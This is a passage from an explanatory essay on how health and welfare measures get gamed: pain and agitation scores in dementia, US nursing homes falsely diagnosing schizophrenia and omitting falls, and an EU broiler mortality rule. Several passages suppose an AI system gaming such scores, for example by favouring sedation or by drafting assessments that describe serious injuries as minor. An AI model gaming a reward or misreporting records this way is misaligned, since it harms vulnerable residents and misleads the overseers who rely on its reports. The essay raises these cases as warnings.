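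*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the PainChek app with another observer scale, the Abbey Pain Scale, in 103 residents of US nursing homes. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek. The app gave more consistent results on retesting than the Abbey scale (0.73 against 0.59). The app's predictive value for severe pain was only 38%, probably because few residents had severe pain.

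In October 2025 the US FDA (2025) authorised the PainChek app for nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia who cannot speak for themselves. Regulators in Europe, the UK, Australia, Canada and Singapore had already cleared it. The US order puts the app in Class II, the middle tier of risk, and makes it available only on prescription, as an aid rather than a standalone diagnostic tool. It lists untreated pain and needless treatment as the risks of a wrong score. Makers of such software must test it against "a relevant clinical reference standard". In this population that means another observer scale, so the software has the same limits as programs that learn from newborn pain scales.

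### Agitation as an objective

Nursing homes often pay more attention to agitation than to pain, because agitation disturbs other people. A common measure is the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory. A nurse rates how often a resident shows each of 29 behaviours, such as pacing, shouting or hitting, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour), so totals run from 29 to 203. A resident who lies still and miserable all day gets 29, the best possible score. Definitions of agitation also vary. *Agitation and mortality in dementia* (Ismail, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 5% and 88% of people with dementia are agitated.

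A system whose objective is a low agitation score might recommend an antipsychotic, a type of drug developed for schizophrenia. Cochrane's *Do antipsychotic medicines reduce agitated behaviour and psychotic symptoms* reviewed the placebo-controlled trials. It mainly found that the newer antipsychotics probably reduce agitation slightly and make a negligible difference to psychosis, according to the summary in Links Medicus' *Systematic Review* (2022). They also make some people drowsy. In a trial of 333 nursing home residents, listed in *Comparative Efficacy, Safety, Tolerability, and Effectiveness of Antipsychotics*, 8–9% of those on the antipsychotic quetiapine became abnormally sleepy, compared with 2% on placebo.

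Antipsychotics also raise the risk of death. *Risk of Death With Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Treatment for Dementia* (Schneider, Dagerman and Insel, 2005) pooled 15 trials, most lasting about three months, and found that 3.5% of patients given the drugs died, compared with 2.3% on placebo. A longer British trial, DART-AD (Ballard, Hanney and colleagues, 2009), randomly assigned 165 people with Alzheimer's disease who were already taking antipsychotics to continue or switch to placebo. After two years, 46% of those assigned to continue were alive, compared with 71% of those assigned to switch. The trial was small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger, but its direction agrees with the pooled trials.

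Evidence from ordinary practice is more mixed. *The consequences of antipsychotic medication use for people living with dementia* (Thant, Zenker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, nearly all observational. Five found death rates 14–20% higher among people taking antipsychotics, several found no significant difference, and one from Taiwan found a lower rate. Doctors choose who gets the drugs, so users and non-users may differ in other ways. Stroke rates rose most just after treatment began, and in one study the rate in the first week was nearly four times the usual rate.

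As with eye disease in premature babies, deaths can improve the score, because a very agitated resident who dies no longer counts towards the average. Regulators have responded by restricting the drugs. The US government also scores nursing homes on how many residents receive them, and homes have gamed that measure too.

Boucaud-Maitre and colleagues' results complicate the case against antipsychotics. After adjustment for delusions, hallucinations and agitation, residents taking the drugs rated their own health-related quality of life 0.14 points higher than other residents did, on a scale where 1 is full health. Staff ratings showed no significant difference. A survey at one point in time cannot show that the drugs caused this, but it suggests that some residents feel better on them in ways that staff miss. Randomised trials could have tested this, but according to Boucaud-Maitre and colleagues,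 Cochrane's reviewers found none that had measured health-related quality of life.

### Treating pain in 18 nursing homes

Agitation can also be a response to pain that a person has no words for. Husebo, Ballard and colleagues (2011), in *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances*, tested whether painkillers would reduce it. They enrolled 352 residents with moderate to severe dementia and significant agitation, in 60 units of 18 Norwegian nursing homes. They randomised whole units, since nurses trained to treat pain could hardly ignore it in half their residents. This costs statistical power, because residents of one unit share staff and routines. With about seven residents per unit and the similarity that the researchers assumed, a trial needs

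1 + (7 − 1) × 0.13 = 1.78

times as many people as one that randomises individuals.

In 33 units, residents received a fixed plan of painkillers for eight weeks. Most started with paracetamol, up to 3 grams a day. Residents already on painkillers could move up to low-dose morphine, a skin patch of the opioid buprenorphine, or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. The other 27 units continued their usual care. After eight weeks, agitation scores were 7.0 points (17%) lower with the plan than with usual care (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 10.3 points). Pain scores on MOBID-2 were 1.3 points lower. When the painkillers stopped, agitation increased again over the next four weeks.

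For comparison, Husebo and colleagues cite three trials of the antipsychotic risperidone that used the same inventory and found advantages of 3%, 13% and 18% over placebo. An AI system given only agitation scores would have little reason to prefer paracetamol to risperidone.

### Did the score fall because pain did?

The painkillers might also have reduced agitation by sedating people, though Husebo and colleagues think this unlikely. About a quarter of the treated residents received a potentially sedating drug, while 63% started on paracetamol, which is not a sedative. The treated residents' thinking and everyday functioning did not become significantly worse than the control group's, and only three residents dropped out because of drowsiness or nausea. The return of agitation after treatment ended is less informative, because it would happen whether the drugs had relieved pain or sedated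 people.

Blinding is a weaker point. The researchers tried to keep the raters unaware of who was being treated, but the control group took no placebo. The Mental Elf, a blog that appraises health research, advised caution for this reason. Carers who guessed that a resident was getting extra help might have rated her as calmer.

A later analysis also leaves the mechanism in doubt. Habiger, Flo and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*, examined individual symptoms in the same trial. At the start, residents in more pain were more irritable and disinhibited, but treatment did not significantly reduce either symptom. It did reduce aggression and restless movement, which had not been linked to pain at the start. About four in ten of the treated residents also had pain scores below the usual cutoff when the trial began.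 Perhaps the scale missed their pain, or perhaps the benefit came mainly from the other residents.

The palliative care doctor Claud Regnard argued in response to the trial that pain is only one cause of distress. In *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, Bonifer reports that Regnard wanted doctors to look for other causes first and warned of side effects such as constipation from opioids. A resident may shout because she is cold, lonely or frightened by a noisy corridor. Giving every resident paracetamol would not treat these causes, and a sedative would hide them.

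Meeting a person's need does not always lower their agitation score. Husebo and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which 25 nursing home residents took paracetamol. The residents became more active and spent more time with other people, but their agitation did not improve, so a system rewarded for low agitation would have stopped the drug.

As with newborns, a pain scale cannot show whether a treatment relieved someone's pain or sedated them. Activity is a more useful measure, since people in less pain tend to move and talk more, while sedated people do less. A home could therefore use hours awake, walking and time spent with others as held-out measures, and keep sedatives out of the system's control. It could also require staff to check for pain, infection, hunger and noise before giving any drug for agitation, because the first response is often wrong. *Pain Assessment for Individuals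 with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* (2021) describes a study in which residents with severe behavioural disturbances received more sedatives, while high pain scores did not lead to painkillers.

### Margo's earlier wishes

Knowing exactly how someone feels today would not settle how much those feelings should count against what the person used to want. The best-known example is Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mystery novels but seemed to jump around in them at random, and she painted the same picture day after day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

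In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin argued that respecting Margo means withholding them.

His argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. People have experiential interests in things they enjoy for how they feel, such as a good meal or a walk. They have critical interests in what they believe makes their life good as a whole, such as raising children well or staying independent. A person can fail in their critical interests without feeling any worse. Dworkin thought that Margo could no longer form critical interests but still had those she had formed earlier, and that a long, dependent decline would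 damage them. He also thought that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Since Margo has lost that ability, her earlier choice is the one that deserves respect. Dworkin accepted that carers might have other good reasons to treat her, but said that doing so would violate her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that most people probably don't plan their lives as a coherent whole, and that many take them a day at a time. She argued that people who sign advance directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them. Doctors would not accept a refusal of surgery from a patient so poorly informed, and Margo can no longer change her mind. Dresser added that if dementia destroys enough of a person's memories and character, it becomes unclear why the earlier person should have authority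 over the later one. She wanted carers to attend to Margo as she is now, a woman who enjoys her life.

People differ on how binding their advance directives should be. Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients how much freedom doctors should have to override their directives if the patients developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. About 39% would allow none, while 31% would give doctors complete freedom. People could state in the directive how binding it should be, which would resolve some cases but not the underlying philosophical question.

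Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) takes a position between the two, arguing that many people with moderate dementia can still value things, not merely want them, even when they can no longer plan how to get them. Someone may care about being useful to others and feel ashamed when she isn't. If so, carers should help her act on the values she has now. Self-reports therefore matter for more than pain and mood, because a system that asks only "Are you comfortable?" would never learn what she cares about.

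### What the law would have a system aim at

Courts have developed two standards for deciding on behalf of someone who cannot. Under substituted judgement, common in the United States, the decision-maker tries to choose what the person would choose if she could, while under best interests the aim is to choose what would be best for her. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone applying the best interests standard to consider the person's beliefs and values and her past and present wishes and feelings. The Act also makes a valid advance refusal of treatment binding, unless the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it.

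Each position gives a care system a different objective.

| Position | What the system would pursue | Antibiotics for Margo? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Her present comfort, within limits set by her earlier wishes | No |
| Dresser | Her present experience and interests | Yes |
| Substituted judgement | The choice it predicts she would make if competent | Probably not |
| Best interests in England | No single quantity; a person weighs past and present wishes | No, if her refusal is valid and still applies; otherwise probably yes |

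Hospitals are unlikely to let an AI system decide whether to give Margo antibiotics, but the same conflict arises in everyday decisions such as meals. Suppose a system plans meals for a lifelong vegetarian with dementia who now reaches for her neighbour's sausages. Under Dresser's view, the system would learn from what she eats and enjoys, and would soon order sausages. Under Dworkin's view, if she was vegetarian out of conviction rather than taste, the system would order only vegetarian food and look for the dish she likes best.

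The objectives also fail in different ways. A system that maximises present contentment could count sedation as success if it misclassified quiet as contentment. Earlier wishes are harder to game because the record is fixed, but the record may be thirty years old or may not cover a particular choice, such as whether to eat sausages. Substituted judgement requires predicting what the person would choose if they were still able to, and relatives are only moderately good at this. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled studies in which patients and their representatives answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment, and found that the representatives correctly predicted the patients' answers 68% of the time. Developers could test a program in the same way on people who can still answer, but they could not check its predictions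 for someone who no longer can.

The English standard is the hardest to write as a score, because the Act gives no weights for past and present wishes. A designer who fixed the weights in advance would be making a decision that the law leaves to whoever is responsible for the person's care at the time. A system could still help by finding the old letter about vegetarianism, recording what she now enjoys eating, and showing both to the decision-maker.

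## How US nursing homes gamed both kinds of measure

Because antipsychotics are risky for people with dementia, the US government publishes the share of each nursing home's residents who receive them. It also publishes the share who have had a fall with a major injury. Both figures count towards a rating that families use to choose a home. For years, both came only from records that the homes completed themselves.

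### The star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates most US nursing homes. It also runs two public insurance programmes: Medicare, mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes. According to CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, each home gets an overall rating of one to five stars, and separate ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality measures. CMS publishes the ratings on the website Care Compare.

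Inspectors visit about once a year, and staffing figures come from payrolls, but most of the quality measures rely on a standard assessment called the Minimum Data Set. According to *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, staff complete this assessment when a resident arrives, every 90 days, after any significant change and when the resident leaves. Inspectors check a sample of assessments for accuracy, but this is only one of their many tasks.

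The share of residents on antipsychotics is an input measure, because it records what the home gives them. It covers long-stay residents (more than 100 days in the home) and excludes those with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, for whom CMS treats the drugs as appropriate. CMS began publishing the figure in 2012 and added it to the star ratings in 2015. The share of residents with an injurious fall is an outcome measure. It counts falls that cause a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a head injury with altered consciousness, or bleeding around the brain.

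### Twenty residents on antipsychotics

The exemption for schizophrenia gives homes an easy way to lower their reported rate of antipsychotic use. Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, none with an exempting diagnosis, and 20 of them take antipsychotics. The home can lower its rate either by taking 15 of those 20 off the drugs or by writing "schizophrenia" in their records.

| What the home does | Residents on the drugs | Published rate |
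|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Stops the drugs for 15 residents | 5 | 5 of 100 = 5% |
| Relabels 15 residents | 20 | 5 of 85 = 5.9% |
| Relabels all 20 | 20 | 0 of 80 = 0% |

Relabelling 15 residents improves the score almost as much as taking them off the drugs, although all 20 still take them. It is also far less work, because recording a new diagnosis takes a few minutes at a computer, while a home that stops a sedating drug may need more staff to find out why a resident is shouting and to respond.

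### What inspectors found in 40 homes

New diagnoses of schizophrenia should be rare in old age, because symptoms usually appear in the teens or early adulthood. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviews 40 reports of inspections carried out between 2018 and 2021. The reviewers chose the reports deliberately, partly because the reports cited homes for misusing antipsychotics, so the review can show how homes gamed the measure but not how many did. The reviewers also accepted the inspectors' accounts without verifying them.

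Staff at several homes admitted adding schizophrenia to residents' records to improve the star rating. One home began doing this after noticing how many of its residents were on antipsychotics, and its published rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. If that home had 100 residents, with 80 on the drugs, and relabelling explained the whole change, staff would have had to relabel 79 of those 80. The published rate would have covered only the 21 residents left in the count.

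At some homes, record software alerted nurses to any resident who was on an antipsychotic but had no schizophrenia diagnosis, and the nurses then added the diagnosis. At another home, a nurse practitioner added it for dozens of residents in one day after a call warning that the drugs were "triggering something".

In some chains, the instructions came from the owners. Company officials told staff at two homes that more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, coma and alcoholism, fell under a "schizophrenia umbrella". Some staff objected. At one home, they reported that the director of nursing refused to sign off assessments until they added a schizophrenia diagnosis.

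Several homes also added schizophrenia to assessments they had already submitted. CMS allows homes to correct mistakes in these, and the homes blamed data entry errors, although the original records had been accurate. In one week, nurses at one home added the diagnosis to the records of at least five residents, with no evidence that a clinician had diagnosed any of them.

The false diagnoses also defeated other safeguards. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs every month and question any antipsychotic prescribed without good reason, and government inspectors look for the same problem. Both rely heavily on the medical record, so a single false entry could mislead the pharmacist, the inspector and the public. The three checks therefore offer much less protection than they would if each used separate evidence.

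Residents' care suffered as well. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of infections and other acute illnesses to schizophrenia before anyone had examined the resident properly. One 85-year-old with the diagnosis had symptoms that were more likely caused by an acute illness, but a psychiatric physician assistant found that nobody had ordered laboratory tests to rule one out. Residents with dementia missed out on dementia care, including non-drug approaches. Relatives who might have objected often did not know about the diagnosis. One court-appointed guardian learned of it only the month before she was due to report to the court.

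CMS fairly replied that its own inspections had uncovered these cases. But inspectors find false diagnoses only in the homes they visit, and usually after residents have been on the drugs for some time.

### How common were false diagnoses?

Researchers can check the assessments of many homes at once against insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. Nursing home staff do not write these bills. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023) compared the two sources for about 239,000 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019. Only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses in the assessments had a matching diagnosis in the previous year's claims. The assessments recorded only 87.8% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in pharmacy claims.

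Where both sources agreed that a resident was on antipsychotics, 16.2% of cases had an exempting diagnosis only in the assessment. If all of those diagnoses were false, the published measure missed about a fifth of the drug use it should have counted. The true share is probably lower, because a doctor may not list an old diagnosis on every bill, and Chen and Grabowski warn that the data from private Medicare plans may be incomplete.

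Another study found much less cause for concern. Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) describes work led by Theresa Shireman on residents with dementia in 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018. Exempting diagnoses rose from 2.2% to a peak of 2.9%, increasing in for-profit homes and decreasing in non-profit ones. Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* adds that Shireman's team found no increase in new diagnoses associated with the policies of either 2012 or 2015.

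These findings can both be right. Many of the unsupported diagnoses that Chen and Grabowski found may have been in the records before the policies began. A small average rise could also come from extreme behaviour in a few homes. If one home in every 113 relabelled 79 of its 100 residents and the others changed nothing, the average would rise by 0.7 percentage points, the whole increase that Shireman's team observed.

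Averages can also hide differences between groups of residents. A study of nearly 3 million residents with dementia between 2011 and 2017 found that schizophrenia codes became more common, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that the diagnosis increased among Black residents with dementia after the 2012 policy. If those diagnoses were false, the measure was least likely to protect the residents who received them.

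The published rate of antipsychotic use fell from 23.9% in 2011 to 14.1% in 2020, and gaming is unlikely to explain most of that. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* found that treatment also became slightly shorter. Residents with dementia who started an antipsychotic before the 2012 policy took it for an average of 125.9 days in the first six months, compared with 120.5 days for those who started afterwards. But some homes may have replaced antipsychotics with other drugs that the measure does not count, so a resident sedated with one of these would still count as a success. Manatt's *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, a critical paper by a consultancy, suggests that the measure may have increased inappropriate use of anticonvulsants, antidepressants and opioids.

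### Falls missing from the assessments

The outcome measure for falls counts only the injuries that staff record, so homes can fake it even though a broken hip is a physical fact. To find unrecorded cases, HHS OIG searched Medicare hospital claims for falls with major injury between July 2022 and June 2023. It matched each one to a nursing home resident who had left for hospital within a day of the admission, then checked whether the home's assessment mentioned the fall. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of these 42,236 falls, or 43%.

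The denominator therefore includes only falls that caused a major injury and led to a hospital stay, among residents enrolled in Medicare. Falls that did not lead to a hospital stay would probably be easier for nursing homes to omit, because they leave no hospital bill.

The figure also combines short-stay and long-stay residents. Homes failed to report 54% of falls among short-stay residents but only 27% among long-stay residents, the only group whose falls count towards the star rating. If protecting the rating were the main motive, we would expect the opposite pattern. Homes may lose track of short-stay residents, many of whom go to hospital and never come back, or may keep poor records. HHS OIG did not investigate the reasons. Whether or not staff intend it, an unreported fall improves the score without making anyone safer.

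A nursing home has less excuse for not knowing about an injury when the resident returns from hospital. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) studied falls between 2011 and 2017 among long-stay residents who came back to the same home soon after their hospital stay. Homes had reported only 60% of these falls. Reporting may have improved since then, though the two studies selected falls differently.

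Homes with published fall rates of 2% or lower left out almost two-thirds of the falls that HHS OIG found, compared with about one-third at homes with rates of 5% or higher. Part of this difference arises because leaving out falls lowers the published rate, but it means that a low rate is poor evidence of safety. One large home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three. It had a published rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and an overall rating of five stars.

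Sanghavi and Chen compared homes that reported few of their falls with homes that reported nearly all of them.

| Average for each group | Reported under 50% of falls | Reported over 80% of falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall rate | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Stars for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
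| Stars for staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |

Hospital stays for falls were about equally common in the two groups. The homes that reported few falls scored better on the quality measures, which relied largely on their own assessments, and worse on inspections and staffing, which were rated from inspectors' findings and payroll records. The differences in star ratings are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if some homes were overstating their own quality.

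The overall star rating had some value. AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary, notes that hospital claims showed more serious falls in homes with fewer stars and in homes with fewer nurses. It also notes that 63% of the residents who fell were cognitively impaired. Many of them could not have told an inspector, or perhaps even a relative, that the home had left their fall out of the record.

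### What a system would learn from these records

A home's published fall rate depends on how often residents fall and how often staff report it:

published rate = true rate × share of falls reported.

Suppose 6% of a nursing home's residents have a serious fall and the home reports 60% of these falls, giving a published rate of 3.6%. The home could lower that rate to 1.8% by preventing half the falls or by reporting only 30% of them. An AI system rewarded for a lower published rate would earn the same reward either way. If the system also drafted the assessments, it might learn that the easiest way to lower the rate was to describe serious injuries as minor.

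A system that never alters the records can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, because the share of falls that homes leave out varies with things the system might be asked to change, such as staffing. If every home left out 43% of its falls, all the published rates would shrink in proportion and comparisons between homes would still be sound. In Sanghavi and Chen's data, the homes that reported few of their falls had 41.7 hours of registered nurses' time per 100 resident-days, compared with 45.6 in the homes that reported nearly all of theirs. The homes that reported few also had a lower published fall rate. A system that compared the two groups would find about 40% more published falls in the homes with more nursing, and might recommend fewer nurses. The hospital claims that AGG describes suggest the opposite.

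Black residents made up 16.3% of residents in homes that reported few of their falls and 8.0% in homes that reported nearly all of them. A system that used the published rates to decide where to send equipment for preventing falls would therefore underestimate the need in homes with more Black residents. For pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying or sitting too long in one position, Sanghavi and Chen found that reporting was better in homes with more Black residents, so a single correction for race would not fix both measures.

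As with newborn pain scores, more data of the same kind would not correct these mistakes. The system's developers would need a record from someone else, such as the hospital that treated the broken hip.

### Checking the drug measure against claims

In 2023, CMS began routinely auditing schizophrenia diagnoses, and it lowers the quality rating of homes whose records are wrong. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced a new version of the antipsychotic measure, which appeared on the website on 28 January 2026, three months later than first planned. The new version combines the assessments with claims from Medicare and Medicaid and similar records from private Medicare plans. The trade magazine Provider explains how the rules differ.

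| | Old measure | Measure since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use that counts | Use recorded for the seven days before an assessment | Also any antipsychotic that a pharmacy supplied during the quarter while the person lived in the home |
| Exempting diagnosis | Recorded in the assessment | Recorded in the assessment and supported by claims |
| Other exclusions | None of the two at right | Residents in hospice care or with gaps in their insurance enrolment |
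| National rate | 14.64% | 16.98% (CMS's estimate) |

In the example of 100 residents, the 15 false diagnoses would no longer lower the published rate unless claims supported them, and without that support the rate would return to 20%. The expected national increase does not measure how much homes had cheated, because it also includes drugs that residents took outside the seven-day period, which even an honest home would not have recorded, and because the new exclusions changed which residents count.

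The increase is also smaller than one might expect from Chen and Grabowski's results. The audits may have reduced false diagnoses by 2025, or the new measure may accept claims that their study did not.

Homes can still try to game the new version. Provider advises nursing home managers to have doctors review diagnoses such as schizophrenia during visits, so that the diagnoses appear on the claim. This is sensible if the resident really has schizophrenia. But a doctor willing to put a false diagnosis in the record might also put it on a bill, although lying to an insurer probably carries a greater legal risk. Claims were a held-out measure until they began to affect the star rating, which gave homes a reason to influence them too.

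The pharmacy rule creates a new error by counting some drug use that never happened. Suppose a hospital starts a resident with dementia on an antipsychotic during a two-day stay and sends her back with a prescription. If the pharmacy fills it before her nursing home can stop the drug, she counts as having received an antipsychotic even if she never takes a tablet in the home. Likewise, a home that takes someone off the drugs mid-quarter gets no credit until a later quarter in which the pharmacy supplies none. The new measure still seems better than the old one, which missed real drug use, because homes can reduce the new error by checking prescriptions promptly. But the rule could discourage a home from taking back a resident whom a hospital has started on the drugs.

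### Two corrections in the first year

The new calculation also wrongly included some residents with a history of schizophrenia in the January figures, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, from the nursing homes' trade association, AHCA/NCAL. CMS removed them in the April 2026 update, recalculated the cut-off points for scores, and said the effect on ratings was not significant.

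A second error counted some hospice residents, whom the measure should leave out, in the figures for the first quarter of 2026. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* attributes the error to incomplete hospice data. It affected about 2% of the residents in the measure, and CMS scheduled the correction for 28 October 2026. Neither error seems to have changed many ratings, but both came from the outside data that CMS had added to make the measure more accurate.

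Recalculating the cut-off points matters because CMS sets them to divide homes into ten equal groups by their rate of antipsychotic use. A home that relabels its residents moves up a group or two and pushes honest homes down. CMS also raises the thresholds for the quality rating as a whole when scores improve. According to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh*, it raised them in July 2026 by half of the average recent improvement. If part of that improvement came from better paperwork, homes that had changed only their care would have to do more to keep the same stars.

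Not every programme has adopted the revised measure. California's health care department, DHCS, is keeping the old version for 2025 and 2026 in a programme that holds nursing homes to quality benchmarks, so that the benchmarks stay consistent. LAO's *ODM Clarifies How Antipsychotics will Impact QIP* (2026) reports that Ohio chose the new version for setting incentive payments from July 2026. The same false diagnosis could therefore still improve a nursing home's result in California after it had stopped doing so in Ohio.

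### Should the drug measure count at all?

Critics want CMS to go further and remove the measure from the star ratings. Project PAUSE (2025), a coalition of national organisations, called it "wholly ineffective" in a letter to the health secretary and said it hindered care suited to each person. Manatt, in a paper supported by the Alliance for Aging Research, objects that the measure treats appropriate and inappropriate prescriptions alike. It notes that the FDA has approved two antipsychotics, in 2016 and 2023, for psychiatric symptoms in people with diseases that can cause dementia. A resident who takes one of them as approved still counts against the home. HHS OIG instead stresses that the FDA has not approved antipsychotics for dementia itself and requires them to carry its strongest warning about the risk of death.

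Input measures do have the weakness described in the objection. The same drug may calm one resident's terrifying hallucinations and leave another too drowsy to eat, but the measure counts both cases the same way. It can also put pressure on honest staff, because if a resident without an exempting diagnosis clearly does better on the drug, the home must accept a worse score, stop a treatment that helps or invent a diagnosis.

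However, removing the measure entirely would leave families with no public count of a treatment that homes have used for the convenience of staff. One of Manatt's other proposals seems better. CMS could keep publishing the rate, with an explanation, but stop counting it towards the star ratings. Homes would then gain less from a false diagnosis, though they would also have less reason to stop unnecessary drugs. CMS could also extend the exemptions to other well-documented needs, but each new one would give homes another label to misuse.

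### Repairing the falls measure

CMS accepted HHS OIG's recommendations on falls and plans to add claims to that measure as well. Its expert advisers were evenly divided between two methods. The narrower one would use claims to correct the severity of falls that a home had reported as causing little or no injury. The broader one would also add falls that appear only in the claims.

The difference matters for the New York home that reported three of its 13 falls. Either method would find the other ten if staff had recorded them as minor, but only the broader method would find them if staff had left them out. Under the narrower method, a home would therefore look better if it omitted a fall than if it recorded the fall as minor. Even the broader method finds a fall only if the resident goes to hospital and the hospital records that a fall caused the injury. If a home kept an injured resident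 in bed, there would be no hospital claim.

In its 2025 report, HHS OIG warned that changing the measure could take years. CMS has begun checking assessments against medical records and plans to tie part of Medicare's payments to the long-stay fall rate. If the payments change before the measure does, homes will have a stronger reason to leave falls unreported while the published rate still depends on what they choose to report.

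## The European rule that ties chicken density to measured outcomes

A European chicken farmer whose flocks have few deaths can earn permission to keep more birds in the same barn. The rule comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007), which covers most indoor farms with at least 500 chickens raised for meat, known as broilers. *What is being measured, and by whom?* (Butterworth, de Jong and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the only EU animal welfare directive of its time that used outcome data to vary how densely a farm could stock its animals.

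The rule rewards a farm for a good outcome by relaxing an input requirement, so the farm may give each bird less space. This makes sense if a low death rate shows that the keeper can run a crowded barn without harming the birds. Butterworth and colleagues cite a paper whose title supports this idea, *Chicken welfare is influenced more by housing conditions than by stocking density* (Dawkins, Donnelly and Jones, 2004). The rule makes less sense if space benefits the birds in ways that death rates don't measure.

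### Three densities

The directive defines stocking density as the total live weight of the birds per square metre of littered floor. The general ceiling is 33 kg, but member states may allow up to 39 kg, or 42 kg, if farms meet further conditions. The European Commission's report on the *application of Directive 2007/43/EC* (2018) gives the share of EU broilers in each tier.

| Maximum density | Main conditions | Share of EU broilers | Birds of 2.5 kg per square metre |
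|---|---|---|---|
| 33 kg | Basic rules on litter, light, feed and inspection | 34% | 13 |
| 39 kg | Also climate limits, detailed records and mortality data for each flock | 40% | 16 |
| 42 kg | Also a clean inspection record and a limit on mortality | 26% | 17 |

The climate limits for the two upper tiers are input measures. Ammonia must not exceed 20 parts per million at the height of the birds' heads, and carbon dioxide must not exceed 3,000. The computer in the German barn that Heck and colleagues studied increased ventilation at these same thresholds. Average humidity must not exceed 70% when it is colder than 10°C outside. Authorities have struggled to check such conditions. The European Commission found that few countries told inspectors how to judge whether ventilation was sufficient, and that only a minority had both defined maximum gas levels and supplied equipment to measure them.

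Because the limit is on weight, a barn full of day-old chicks is far below it. The limit matters just before slaughter, or just before "thinning", when a farmer removes part of the flock early to make room for the rest.

Austria, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and the UK (then a member) chose not to use some or all of the higher densities. Germany and the UK cited evidence that crowding could harm welfare. France had 55% of the birds in the top tier. Dutch farms had kept 45 to 50 kg of chickens per square metre before the directive, so even the top tier gave their birds more room.

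### The mortality limit

To use the top tier, a farm must have had no deficiencies in official checks over the past two years, and the keeper must follow a guide to good practice. In addition, at least seven consecutive flocks from the barn must each have had a cumulative daily mortality rate below

1% + 0.06% × slaughter age in days.

The mortality limit is 1 + 2.52 = 3.52% for birds slaughtered at 42 days and 3.1% for those slaughtered at 35 days. The fixed 1% presumably allows for weak chicks that die soon after arrival. The rest allows a flock of 20,000 to lose about 12 birds a day.

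The daily rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of birds present that day, and the cumulative rate is the sum of the daily rates. If a farmer places 20,000 chicks and 670 die at a steady pace over 42 days, the cumulative rate is about 3.4%, which is within the limit. This is slightly higher than the 3.35% found by dividing 670 by 20,000, because the number of birds present shrinks as birds die.

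Shortly before slaughter, the keeper finds 40 birds that can hardly walk. The directive requires keepers to treat such birds, or cull them immediately if they are likely to suffer. It also counts every culled bird as a death. Culling all 40 adds 40/19,330, or 0.2 percentage points, and raises the flock's mortality rate to about 3.6%, over the limit. If the keeper instead loads them onto the lorry and they arrive alive, the rate stays at 3.4%.

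The European Commission describes this incentive in its 2018 report, noting that keepers often see losing the higher density as a penalty, and that those who might otherwise cull birds for welfare reasons may instead send possibly unfit birds to slaughter. The Commission does not estimate how often this happens.

The size of the penalty suggests that the temptation is real. A keeper who exceeds the limit without an acceptable explanation must use a lower density for the next seven flocks. If the barn in the example was full at 42 kg, dropping to 39 kg would mean about 1,430 fewer birds per flock, or about 10,000 over all seven. Seven flocks take about a year, including ten days of cleaning between flocks.

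Keepers are tempted to avoid culling mainly when mortality is near the limit. A keeper whose flock is at 2.5% can cull 40 birds and stay under the limit, while one whose flock has reached 5% is already over it, so more culls make little difference. Near the limit, the pressure comes late in the flock's life, when the birds are heaviest and probably most often lame. Thinning adds to the pressure because culls then count against a smaller flock. If 6,000 birds had already left the barn, the same 40 culls would count against about 13,330 birds and add 0.3 points instead of 0.2.

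In this example every figure is accurate, yet lame birds go through catching, loading and a journey because of how the rule counts them. US nursing homes, by contrast, improved their scores by recording false information.

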